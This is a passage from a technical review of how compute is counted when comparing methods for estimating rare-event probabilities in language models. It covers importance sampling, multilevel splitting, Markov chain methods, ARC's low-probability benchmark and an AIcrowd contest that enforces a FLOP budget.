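| Both models, the search and the judge | 20,000 | 4,300 | 4.7 |

Counting the judge's compute favors importance sampling, because naive sampling has far more replies to judge. The more compute the judge needs, the closer the true saving comes to the saving in samples. But the table spreads the search's compute over all 313 queries. For a single query, the search alone would take 13,000 units with judging, and the ratio would fall to 1.25.

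### When training takes more than it saves

Yang and colleagues report ratios both with and without the compute for training their altered model. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small generates ten tokens, and the event occurs when three given words appear in a given order. The table shows how much more efficient their method is than naive sampling when 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

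| Event probability | Naive samples needed | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.59 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 12 | 0.017 |
| $1.03 \times 10^{-4}$ | 28,999 | 113 | 0.42 |
| $3.02 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 388 | 1.4 |
| $5.75 \times 10^{-6}$ | 521,040 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 2,090 | 35 |

For the first event, a twelvefold gain becomes a roughly sixtyfold loss. Dividing the second column by the last gives between 68,000 and 69,000 in every row, so the method uses about as much compute as 68,000 naive samples and is worth using only if naive sampling would need more than that.

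The choice of unit also affects the training figures. For events that involve a single word, Yang and colleagues generate 38,400 texts during training. Their measured times imply that each text took about 1.3 times as long as a naive sample when texts were 10 tokens long, and 2.5 times as long at 50 tokens. Counting FLOPs, one would expect a ratio of roughly four: one unit to generate the text, two for the forward and backward passes that adjust the LoRA matrices, and one for the original model to score it. The measured ratios may be lower because passes over a finished text run faster per token than generation does.

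### Equal samples with different overheads

Liu and colleagues compared their splitting method with Angell and colleagues' method by giving each the same total number of samples. On one story prompt, with an event probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, each run used 14,336 samples. Naive sampling with as many samples would have 2.16 times the variance that the best version of the splitting method had over 40 runs, but only 0.6 times the variance of Angell and colleagues' method. However, 40 runs are few for measuring a variance, and Angell and colleagues' method was not designed for this small story model.

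A gain of 2.16 leaves little room for overhead. The splitting method generates as many tokens as naive sampling, but in the later part of each reply it also runs the toxicity classifier at every pause to decide which partial replies to duplicate. Suppose the classifier runs 12 times per reply instead of once. If each run takes a share $s$ of the compute for generating a reply, the two methods are equally efficient when

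$$1 + 12s = 2.16\,(1 + s), \qquad s \approx 0.12.$$

If the classifier takes more than 12% of the generation compute, naive sampling would be better. Checking partial replies takes somewhat less compute, since they are shorter.

Liu and colleagues report that their splitting method took less elapsed time on similar hardware than the methods that learn a proposal, because it has nothing to train. It can also reuse its samples if the definition of the event changes. When they widened the event by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, one version of the method used its old samples to give an estimate within 1.2% of the reference. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 58%, because its samples came from a distribution built for the narrower event. An evaluator who expects to revise the definition can therefore spread the compute over several events with the splitting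 method, but may have to start again with Angell and colleagues' method.

### Chains that rewrite part of a text

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through complete texts. The story model it studies has 8 million parameters and continues a fixed 16-token prompt with 100 more tokens. One of the rare events is an unusually high score on a readability formula, which means the text is very hard to read.

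Each step cuts the current text at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If $\phi$ is the readability score of the old text and $\phi'$ that of the new one, the chain accepts the new text with probability

$$\min\left(1,\, e^{-\lambda(\phi' - \phi)}\right).$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the chain favours extreme scores, and a negative value favours high ones. The model's probabilities cancel out of the rule for accepting a new ending because the model generated that ending, so a step needs no separate pass to compute them. The chain moves through ten values of $\lambda$, from weak to strong. A reweighting formula then combines the texts from all ten values with some ordinary samples into one estimate of the original distribution.

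On average the cut falls in the middle, so a step generates about 50 tokens, half as many as a fresh sample. Dorman and colleagues therefore matched the two methods by tokens. Naive sampling produced 4.2 million texts of 100 tokens. The chains took about 8 million steps of 50 tokens, plus 200,000 ordinary samples. Each method used about 420 million tokens, but the chains produced nearly twice as many texts. If a judge model rather than a simple formula scored the texts, the chains would need nearly twice as many judgements, and the budgets would no longer match.

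The token count rightly includes the text discarded from the analysis. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each chain, when it may still be far from its target distribution, and every value of $\lambda$ for which parallel chains disagreed too much. About 7 million of the 8 million texts remained.

With the same number of tokens, the chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower. But the estimates had not fully converged, and in some parts of the tails, doubling the length of the chains changed the estimate by nearly 100%. Successive texts also share their openings, and the chain rarely replaces an early token, because doing so discards nearly everything that made the text extreme.

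Yang and colleagues tried this method on events where a given word appears in the text. They allowed it 1.38 times the total compute, including training, of one of their own estimates. It was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no hits for probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. Dorman and colleagues warn that their method needs a quantity that changes gradually, and a word either appears or doesn't, so the result depends on finding a good substitute score to guide the chain.

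### Equal FLOPs, different times

Matching estimators by tokens also roughly matches their FLOPs, but not their elapsed time. This is because the steps of a chain have to run one after another, while naive samples can run together in a batch of any size.

As an example, we can apply Dorman and colleagues' design to the 8-billion-parameter model and the invented chip. Their figures imply 20 chains of 400,000 steps each, with ten chains towards each end of the scale. Each chain must generate 20 million tokens one after another. At 4 milliseconds per token, this takes 80,000 seconds, whether the chip runs one chain or all 20 together. Naive sampling needs 16,800 batches of 250 replies, and each batch takes 0.4 seconds. The table includes the 200,000 ordinary samples that go with the chains.

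| Design | Tokens generated | Texts written at once | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 420 million | 250 | 1.9 hours |
| 20 chains of 400,000 steps | 420 million | 20 | 22 hours |
| 250 chains of 32,000 steps | 420 million | 250 | 1.9 hours |

All three designs take about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. The 20 chains take 12 times as long because the chip reads all the weights to produce only 20 tokens at a time. The figures assume that a chain can start its next step as soon as it finishes the previous one. If all the chains had to wait for the longest rewrite in each round, their times would nearly double.

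The last row shows that using more, shorter chains can remove the delay, but the estimate may be worse. Each chain would spend only 3,200 steps at each value of $\lambda$ instead of 40,000, so the discarded early steps could make up a much larger share of the chain. Adding chains also doesn't reduce the bias, and Dorman and colleagues' error analysis suggested that longer chains would help more.

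An evaluator with a dozen prompts can do better by running all the prompts' chains, 20 per prompt, in one batch. The answers still take 22 hours, but the chip time per prompt is then about the same as for naive sampling.

For large models, Dorman and colleagues propose having a smaller model write the new endings, so that the large model only computes the probability of each finished text. They note that this replaces one call to the large model per token with one call per text. That call still processes all the tokens, so the large model performs as many FLOPs as before, and the small model adds its own. The method saves time, but it saves a lot only when batches are small.

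### Long texts and memory

Batching lets the chip read the weights once for many replies, but it must also read a separate cache for each reply. Suppose the cache of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 0.13 megabytes per token. With 250 replies of 100 tokens, reading the caches adds less than a millisecond to each step. At 4,000 tokens per reply, it adds about 33 milliseconds, eight times as long as reading the weights, and a larger batch no longer helps.

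Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, show that counting this traffic can change which configuration looks best. They study how to spend a fixed budget on competition maths problems, where one can use a larger model, let it write for longer, or let it try more often. Their unit, the equivalent FLOP, adds memory traffic to arithmetic:

$$\text{equivalent FLOPs} = C_{\text{comp}} + I \times C_{\text{mem}}.$$

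Here $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of FLOPs, $C_{\text{mem}}$ is the amount of data read from memory, and $I$ is the number of FLOPs the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one unit of data. They assume large batches and so leave out the weights. For $N$ attempts at the same problem, with a prompt of $L_{\text{in}}$ tokens, replies of $L_{\text{out}}$ tokens and a cache of size $D$ per token, the traffic is

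$$C_{\text{mem}} = 2L_{\text{in}}L_{\text{out}}D + N L_{\text{out}}^2 D.$$

The first term has no $N$ because all the attempts share the prompt's cache. The second grows with the square of the reply length, so doubling the length quadruples that traffic.

When only FLOPs were counted, the most efficient way to solve many problems was to sample repeatedly from small models. When memory traffic was included, a model with 14 billion parameters and fewer attempts did better, and smaller models were rarely worth using. Choosing by the second measure reached the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources. These results were calculated from the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip, not timed, and the threshold was 14 billion parameters in one family of models but 7 billion in another.

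Small models look worse under this measure because their caches are large for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B's cache takes 3.5 gigabytes, almost three times as much as the model itself, while Qwen3-32B's takes 8 gigabytes. The larger model has about 53 times as many parameters but only 2.3 times as much cache. In rare-event work, using a small model to generate candidate texts for a large one would therefore reduce time much less than it reduces FLOPs when the texts are long and the batches are large.

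### The case for and against elapsed time

Elapsed time includes everything that a count of samples, tokens or FLOPs can miss, such as memory traffic, judging, training and waiting. Someone who rents chips by the hour needs to know the total time added up across all the chips, while someone with a deadline needs to know how long the answer takes to arrive.

The main objection to comparing elapsed times is that they depend on the program and the hardware as well as the method. In the worked example, naive sampling took 1.9 hours in batches of 250. If the program wrote one reply at a time, the same 4.2 million replies would take 19 days, and the 20 chains would look far faster at 22 hours. Comparing times is therefore fair only if each method runs with a batch size that suits it. Authors may also put more effort into speeding up their own method than into speeding up the baseline.

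Timings also go out of date. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that chips' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than their memory speed, which makes small batches and long texts relatively slower on each new generation. A ranking by seconds may therefore change on newer chips, even though today's FLOP counts will still be correct.

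## A language model benchmark recounted under several rules

The Alignment Research Center designed its benchmark as a simple setting for comparing ways to estimate low probabilities. Wu and Hilton found that, with roughly 65,536 calls per target, importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by extrapolation from activations and then naive sampling. That ranking depends on the accounting rule and on how they scored errors. Parulekar and Liu have since run the same estimators on the same task, added one of their own, and published FLOPs and running times, so the comparison can be redone under other rules.

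The benchmark pairs three models with eight prompt distributions, giving 24 combinations. In every distribution, the tokens at different positions are independent. For each combination, Wu and Hilton chose up to 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. One reference run of $2^{32}$ prompts on the two-layer model takes $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, using Parulekar and Liu's figure of $3.5 \times 10^8$ FLOPs per forward pass. Both teams developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for testing.

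### How the four estimators work

ITGIS uses its averaged gradients to score how much each token $v$ at each position $i$ would raise the target's logit. With $s_i(v)$ as that score, it draws each position separately from

$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T},$$

where $p_i$ is the original distribution and $T$ is a temperature. A low temperature strongly favours the tokens with high scores. ITGIS works in 256 batches of 256 prompts and updates the scores after each batch. Because it chooses every token independently, it can miss outputs that require a particular combination of tokens.

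MHIS, short for Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, can find such combinations. Wu and Hilton define its sampling distribution over whole prompts:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, which is why MHIS needs its gradient-guided random walk. The constant that makes these probabilities add up to one would require a sum over every possible prompt. MHIS avoids this by dividing the total weight of the hits by the total weight of all the samples.

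For each target token, QLD picks a direction $d$ in which a short move gives the target the highest logit. It splits each stored activation into a part $a$ along $d$ and a part $b$ perpendicular to it. The estimate is the share of recombined pairs of $a$ and $b$ for which the target has the highest logit. For a fixed $b$, the difference between the target's logit and any other token's is linear in the length of $a$, so the lengths that give the target the highest logit form a single interval. QLD can count the lengths in that interval from a sorted list.

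Parulekar and Liu call their splitting method GA-AMLS, for Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting. It ranks activations by their margin, the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and stops when the margin threshold reaches zero. It guides its moves with a fitted Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. It estimates a probability under this distribution, which may differ from the probability under real prompts.

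### Rankings under different losses

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with two losses. One is the squared error of the logarithm. The other is the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$ is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

Neither has a finite value when the estimate is zero, and importance samplers often return zero for rare targets. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a function whose parameters they chose with the reference probabilities.

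The adjustment can greatly reduce a method's loss. Suppose a sampler returns zero for a target with probability $10^{-7}$. If the fitted function turns every zero into $10^{-8}$, the estimate is only ten times too low, and the Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7 instead of infinite. The function can also scale down the estimates of a method that consistently overestimates. The adjusted losses therefore measure how much information the estimates contain. This is useful for research, but someone with a new model and no reference probabilities would have only the raw estimates.

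Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero, so they could score raw estimates:

$$q^{\alpha - 2}\int_q^p \frac{t - q}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ controls how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two count about equally, and without $\varepsilon$ an error by a factor of $m$ in either direction would have a loss of $2\sqrt{m} + 2/\sqrt{m} - 4$. At $\alpha = 2$ the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, and underestimates count far more than overestimates.

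| Size of error | $\alpha = 1.5$, either direction | $\alpha = 2$, too high | $\alpha = 2$, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

With Parulekar and Liu's choices of $\varepsilon$, a zero estimate for a target of probability $10^{-7}$ has a loss of about 330 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and about 300,000 at $\alpha = 2$. These are the average losses they report over the eight distributions:

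| Model | $\alpha$ | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS is the most accurate on two models and nearly ties with QLD on the third. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD is the most accurate on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to its loss at $\alpha = 2$, while a few large underestimates dominate GA-AMLS's average loss.

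None of these averages is good in absolute terms. A single estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 110 has a loss of 17, and one that is wrong by a factor of nearly 1,300 has a loss of 67. The worst targets account for much of each average. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 on random hexadecimal strings but averages 19 on the other seven distributions, where QLD averages 52.

QLD beats both importance samplers in every row, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result, even though the loss at $\alpha = 2$ is nearly the same as one of Wu and Hilton's losses. The most likely reason is that Parulekar and Liu scored zeros without a fitted adjustment. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that made a search routine reject valid solutions near a boundary, and say this made QLD more accurate. Their results agree with Wu and Hilton's on one point, that ITGIS does better than MHIS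 on the smallest model and worse on the largest.

Which method does better also depends on how rare the targets are. Parulekar and Liu grouped targets by how often each appeared in the reference run. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS had the lower loss on all three models for targets with fewer than 2,000 appearances, or a probability below about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. For more frequent targets, QLD did better on the two larger models. The rarest targets have noisy reference probabilities, but GA-AMLS also did better on targets with 50 to 200 appearances, where the reference error is at most about 14%.

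A recount should change the accounting rule but not the loss, so the rest of this comparison uses raw estimates and $\alpha = 1.5$ unless another loss is specified.

### Recounting the compute

The table recalculates the compute for the two-layer model and one distribution of prompts. Apart from the seconds per target, its totals are derived from the published settings and costs and do not appear in either paper.

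| Rule | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls, 1 target | 65,536 | 65,536 | 98,304 | 65,536 |
| Calls with gradients priced in, 1 target | 65,536 | 131,000–197,000 | 197,000–295,000 | 65,536 |
| Model calls, 256 targets | 65,536 | 16.8 million | 25.2 million | 65,536 |
| FLOPs, 1 target | $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.7$–$3.4 \times 10^{15}$ |
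| FLOPs, 256 targets | $8.8 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | $6.8$–$8.7 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Seconds, 1 target | 1.3 | 72 | 132 | 408 |
| Time, 256 targets | 6 minutes | 5.1 hours | 9.4 hours | 29 hours |

The FLOP rows include the forward passes that collect activations for QLD and GA-AMLS, which take about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs in total. The time rows exclude these passes, but they probably take a minute or less, since ITGIS runs as many forward passes and also computes gradients in 72 seconds. The range for GA-AMLS covers the totals that Parulekar and Liu give for the three models.

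Even in the first row, the methods use different amounts of compute. MHIS discards its early steps as burn-in, while the walk moves towards its target distribution, and these steps bring its total to 1.5 times the nominal budget. ITGIS and MHIS also need a gradient for each sample, so each of their calls takes as much compute as two or three forward passes. For a single target, MHIS therefore uses 3 to 4.5 times as much compute as QLD on the same nominal budget.

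Parulekar and Liu count FLOPs differently for the two importance samplers. For ITGIS they count only forward passes, so the table doubles their figure of $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ to include the input gradients. For MHIS they count forward and backward passes and get $6.9 \times 10^{13}$, three times the undoubled ITGIS figure. That total matches either 98,304 samples at two passes each or 65,536 samples at three. If MHIS drew 98,304 samples and computed full gradients, the true figure would be about $10^{14}$. ITGIS appears to use a third of the FLOPs of MHIS on the published numbers, but about two thirds when its gradients are included.

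Sharing activations across targets has a much larger effect than gradients. QLD reuses its activations for all 256 targets, so it needs 256 times fewer calls than ITGIS. The gap in FLOPs is about 13 times, because QLD still does some arithmetic for every target. For a single target, the FLOP gap is less than a factor of two.

Even the 13-fold gap may understate QLD's advantage. Its published $3.3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per target are close to the number needed to multiply all 65,536 activations by the output matrix. A program could do that multiplication once and store the logits, which would take about 13 gigabytes at four bytes each. The logits of any part $b$ are the stored logits minus a multiple of the logits of $d$, so each further target would need perhaps a hundredth of the arithmetic.

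GA-AMLS changes rank more than any other method when the counting rule changes. It ties with QLD for the fewest full model calls, but it uses 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs per target. Its total FLOPs for 256 targets are about half those of the reference run it is meant to replace.

The usual theory of splitting counts draws from the distribution above the current threshold. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) assumes that each draw takes a fixed amount of compute, and adds the compute for sorting. The published FLOP totals imply roughly 30 to 38 levels for GA-AMLS, so with 2,000 points per level it makes 60,000 to 76,000 such draws, which is close to the benchmark's budget. But the theory assumes direct draws from the conditional distribution, while GA-AMLS takes 900 moves to approximate each one.

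GA-AMLS compares better on elapsed time than on FLOPs. It performs nearly 60 times as many FLOPs as ITGIS but takes less than six times as long. One probable reason is that it spends nearly all its time on large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do efficiently, while ITGIS runs many small steps through the layers. In the same timings, QLD is still about 300 times faster than GA-AMLS.

### Naive sampling with the same compute

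Naive sampling can also share its samples between targets, but in Wu and Hilton's comparison it had only $2^{16}$ samples, the budget for a single target. Running ITGIS separately for 256 targets takes $256 \times 2^{16} = 2^{24}$ samples, or 16.8 million. With that many, naive sampling would get about 17 hits on a target with probability $10^{-6}$, for a relative error of 24%.

By Parulekar and Liu's counts, about a quarter of the targets appeared at least 2,000 times in the reference run, so each would get about eight hits or more from $2^{24}$ samples. About half appeared fewer than 200 times and would usually get none.

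The same counts can be used to estimate the average loss of shared naive sampling. With $N$ samples, a target of probability $q$ gets no hits with probability about $e^{-Nq}$, and the resulting estimate of zero has a loss of roughly $2\sqrt{q/\varepsilon} - 4$. Estimates based on one or more hits add very little to the average loss. In the table, naive sampling is allotted the same FLOPs as each of the other methods uses for 256 targets on the two-layer model. The last column is approximate because it is calculated as if the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each of Parulekar and Liu's groups.

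| Method | Its average loss | Naive samples for the same FLOPs | Expected loss of naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 54 | 2.5 million | 120 |
| ITGIS | 443 | 34 million | 32 |
| MHIS | 453 | 50 million | 25 |
| GA-AMLS | 51 | 1.9 billion | below 1 |

By this calculation, only QLD beats naive sampling. The result for GA-AMLS is the least surprising, since half a reference run finds even a target of probability $10^{-9}$ about twice on average. The methods rank in the same order at $\alpha = 2$.

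For the importance samplers, the result depends partly on how the loss treats estimates of zero. At $\alpha = 1.5$, returning zero for a target of probability $10^{-9}$ has a loss of only 30, the same as an estimate that is off by a factor of 290. Naive sampling would return zero for nearly all of the rarest targets and still have a moderate average loss. An estimator that always returned zero would have an average loss of roughly 600, so the 707 for ITGIS on the four-layer model suggests that its raw estimates were of little use there. With Wu and Hilton's fitted adjustment, the importance samplers might do better than shared naive sampling after all, but that would need to be tested.

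Whether GA-AMLS beats naive sampling depends on the number of targets. For one target on the two-layer model, the FLOPs used by GA-AMLS are enough for 7.6 million naive samples, which give an expected loss of about 70, compared with 51 for GA-AMLS. For two targets, the methods are about equal. On the other two models, where GA-AMLS is more accurate, the methods become equal somewhere between five and a dozen targets. GA-AMLS is therefore a reasonable choice for one particular output, but naive sampling is probably better for screening the whole vocabulary of a model this small.

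On a much larger model, the same FLOPs would produce far fewer naive samples, because the compute for a forward pass grows much more than the compute for a GA-AMLS check.

### Tuning

The recount so far leaves out the compute used to choose a temperature, which both importance samplers need. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 on 100 targets, separately for each method, model and distribution. Each search therefore took 900 runs, about 3.5 times as much compute as the 256 runs that produced the results. Including the search raises the ITGIS total for 256 targets from 16.8 million calls to 76 million. With the same compute, counting gradients, naive sampling could draw about 150 million samples, enough for at least seven hits on about half of the targets.

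Whether to count tuning compute depends on how often the settings will be reused. Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's temperatures, so they used no compute to tune the importance samplers. A team with a new model would have to repeat the search or use a temperature that might not suit the model.

The 100 tuning targets had probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, and Parulekar and Liu used the same range for GA-AMLS. They point out that ordinary sampling can estimate such probabilities on a modest budget, so the tuning requires no knowledge of the rare targets. Ten million forward passes give an average of 100 hits on a target with probability $10^{-5}$, and all the tuning targets can share those passes. That is as many calls as 153 runs of ITGIS, but less than half a percent of the reference run. Wu and Hilton's fitted adjustment requires probabilities for the rare targets themselves,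 so it depends on all $2^{32}$ passes of the reference run. Leaving each target out of its own fit would prevent overfitting, but the adjustment would still require those probabilities.

Tuning GA-AMLS takes more compute because each of its runs takes more. Judging by the published FLOP totals, a target with probability $10^{-4}$ would need about 18 levels. If the tuning runs used 2,000 points and 750 moves per level, testing one configuration on 100 targets took about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs for each model and distribution, and testing eleven configurations would take as much as the reference run.

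The choice of settings strongly affected accuracy. The median tuning loss was about five times higher with a Gaussian than with a Student-t distribution. On the hexadecimal strings, Parulekar and Liu found that GA-AMLS underestimated 92% of targets by a factor of 1,000 or more with a Gaussian, 50% with slightly heavier tails, 8% with the tails they chose, and none with the heaviest tails they tried. The test had only 12 targets per distribution, so 8% is one target. These changes don't much affect the FLOPs per move, so a well-tuned version and a badly tuned one would look alike under any accounting rule.

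Parulekar and Liu also tried to match compute in their own tuning. They compared gradient-guided moves with plain random moves, and allowed the plain version 1,500 moves per level instead of 750 because it computes no gradients. But these gradients take almost no arithmetic compared with checking the logits, which both versions do at every move, so the plain version had about twice as much compute. Its best configurations still typically had about twice the loss, so the conclusion that guided moves are better holds despite the error in matching.

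### Larger budgets

More compute would help some of these methods far more than others. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, including some on which GA-AMLS had done especially badly. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the error was specific to the target and recurred in every run, so averaging more runs would hardly reduce it. But the runs reused the same stored activations, so they don't measure how much the estimates would change with new ones.

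This suggests that much of GA-AMLS's compute is unnecessary. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, a point's margin became nearly independent of its earlier value after about 9 to 13 moves, but each level has 900. If 90 moves per level worked as well, the FLOPs per target would fall by a factor of ten. GA-AMLS would still use about 80 times as many FLOPs as QLD, and naive sampling would still have the lower expected loss for 256 targets, but it would take about ten times as many targets as before for naive sampling to catch up. Nobody has published results with the shorter setting, and other properties of the activations may take longer to settle than the margin.

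QLD, by contrast, uses so little compute that a budget matched by FLOPs over 256 targets would allow it many more activations. But its accuracy levels off, and on Wu and Hilton's adjusted losses it stays worse than importance sampling even with many more samples. A more generous accounting rule for QLD therefore would not change the ranking of QLD and importance sampling, although Parulekar and Liu's bug fix and their scoring of raw estimates did.

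## A public contest with an enforced FLOP budget

Wu and Hilton limited the number of model calls in their benchmark and left others to work out the FLOPs. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the contest platform AIcrowd started a contest that limits FLOPs directly. A program counts each estimator's FLOPs as it runs, and an estimator that exceeds its budget gets no credit for its answer. Entrants estimate averages rather than the probabilities of rare events, but the contest is an unusually hard test of FLOP accounting because they can win prize money by finding operations whose FLOPs the program undercounts.

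### Estimating an average without sampling

The contest builds on *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). (The Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that alternately multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and replaces negative entries with zero (ReLU). The weights are random but fixed, and the inputs are vectors of independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all possible inputs. Sampling does this by running the network on many random inputs.

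Their method, cumulant propagation, uses cumulants to summarize how the values in each layer are distributed, starting from the known distribution of the inputs and without running the network on any of them. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$, the value before the ReLU is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\|w\|$, so its average after the ReLU is exactly $\|w\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such values, so its value before the ReLU is also close to Gaussian, and the method can approximate the mean and variance from those of the layer before, continuing layer by layer to the output. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$ usually makes the answer more accurate but takes many more FLOPs.

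Wu and colleagues prove that their most efficient version needs fewer FLOPs than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the target error is small, the number of layers is fixed and the activation functions are polynomial. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. It also did poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could increase the error.

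These comparisons depend on how Wu and colleagues counted FLOPs. They extended PyTorch's counter to include element-by-element arithmetic, which it normally ignores. Their method uses far more of this arithmetic than sampling does, so including it makes the count less favourable to their method. They also subtracted FLOPs that symmetry makes redundant, which favours their method. For example, the covariance of neurons 3 and 7 is the same as that of 7 and 3, so a program needs to calculate it only once. Their program calculates both, so the published totals are for a more efficient program that had not yet been written. For wide networks, the subtraction reduces the FLOPs of the basic version's matrix step to 7/18 of the full amount at $K = 3$ and 5/32 at $K = 4$.

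Measured by elapsed time, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse relative to sampling than when measured by FLOPs. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the redundant arithmetic and to a few operations that run slowly in Python. They expect better code to close most of the gap.

In one experiment on rare events, they estimated how often a value in the last layer of a four-layer network exceeds 3. They gave sampling 5,695 passes to match the FLOPs of their third-order method. With that many passes, naive sampling is of little use for probabilities below about one in 5,695. At probabilities a hundred times lower, their method had a relative error below 30%. Naive sampling would need about 6.3 million passes to match that accuracy, or 1,100 times as many FLOPs. Their method beat every alternative they tried until the probability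 was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. For still rarer events, no method did much better than always estimating the probability as zero.

### How the contest counts FLOPs

Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron. The ranking uses only the estimates for the final layer. Entrants may use any method, including sampling and cumulants. They do their calculations in flopscope, which imitates NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays.

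Before running an operation, flopscope calculates its FLOP count from the sizes of the arrays. Multiplying a $256 \times 256$ matrix by a vector takes 65,536 multiply-adds, each of which counts as one FLOP in AIcrowd's original description. If the count fits within the remaining budget, flopscope subtracts it and runs the operation. Otherwise, it stops the program, and the grader replaces the estimates for that network with zeros.

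AIcrowd set flopscope's weights, such as the 16 for an exponential, by measuring how many floating-point instructions a processor executes for each operation. Operations on symmetric matrices count as fewer FLOPs, as in the count by Wu and colleagues. A symmetric $256 \times 256$ matrix has only 32,896 distinct entries, so applying an operation to every entry counts as about half as many FLOPs as it would for a non-symmetric matrix of the same size.

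In the first rounds, entrants could also run code outside flopscope. AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer* gives the formula for the total charge,

$$C = F + \lambda R,$$

where $F$ is the number of counted FLOPs, $R$ is the time in seconds spent on uncounted work, and $\lambda$ is $10^{11}$ FLOPs per second. One millisecond of ordinary Python therefore costs as much as 190 forward passes of the first contest network, with a multiply-add counted as one.

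That network has eight layers of width 256, so a pass takes $8 \times 256^2 = 524{,}288$ multiply-adds. AIcrowd's task description sets a budget of about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$, enough for about 65,000 passes, which is almost exactly the $2^{16}$ model calls in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The later budgets appear larger because they use a different counting convention.

| Round | Width × layers | Budget in FLOPs | Passes, multiply-add counted as one | Passes, multiply-add counted as two |
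|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 256 × 8 | $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 131,000 | 66,000 |

By Phase 1, flopscope was counting a multiply-add as two FLOPs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that put 66,048 points through 31 layers. This takes $1.34 \times 10^{11}$ multiply-adds, and an ordinary calculation used $2.69 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, about twice as many. The FLOP totals in the warm-up's documentation fit the same convention. The budget therefore allowed about $2^{16}$ sampling passes in every round, even though it doubled in FLOPs for the same eight-layer network.

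### The floor in the score

The score in the task description is the mean squared error of the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a floor of one half:

$$\text{score} = \text{MSE} \times \max\left(0.5,\ \frac{C}{B}\right).$$

Lower is better. If one sampled pass has variance $V$ and costs $c$, an unbiased sampler that spends $C$ has an error of $Vc/C$. As long as it spends at least half the budget, its score is

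$$\frac{Vc}{C} \times \frac{C}{B} = \frac{Vc}{B},$$

which is its work-normalised variance divided by the budget. The amount spent cancels out, so the sampler gets the same score from half the budget as from all of it. Below half, its error keeps growing while the multiplier stays at 0.5, so its score gets worse.

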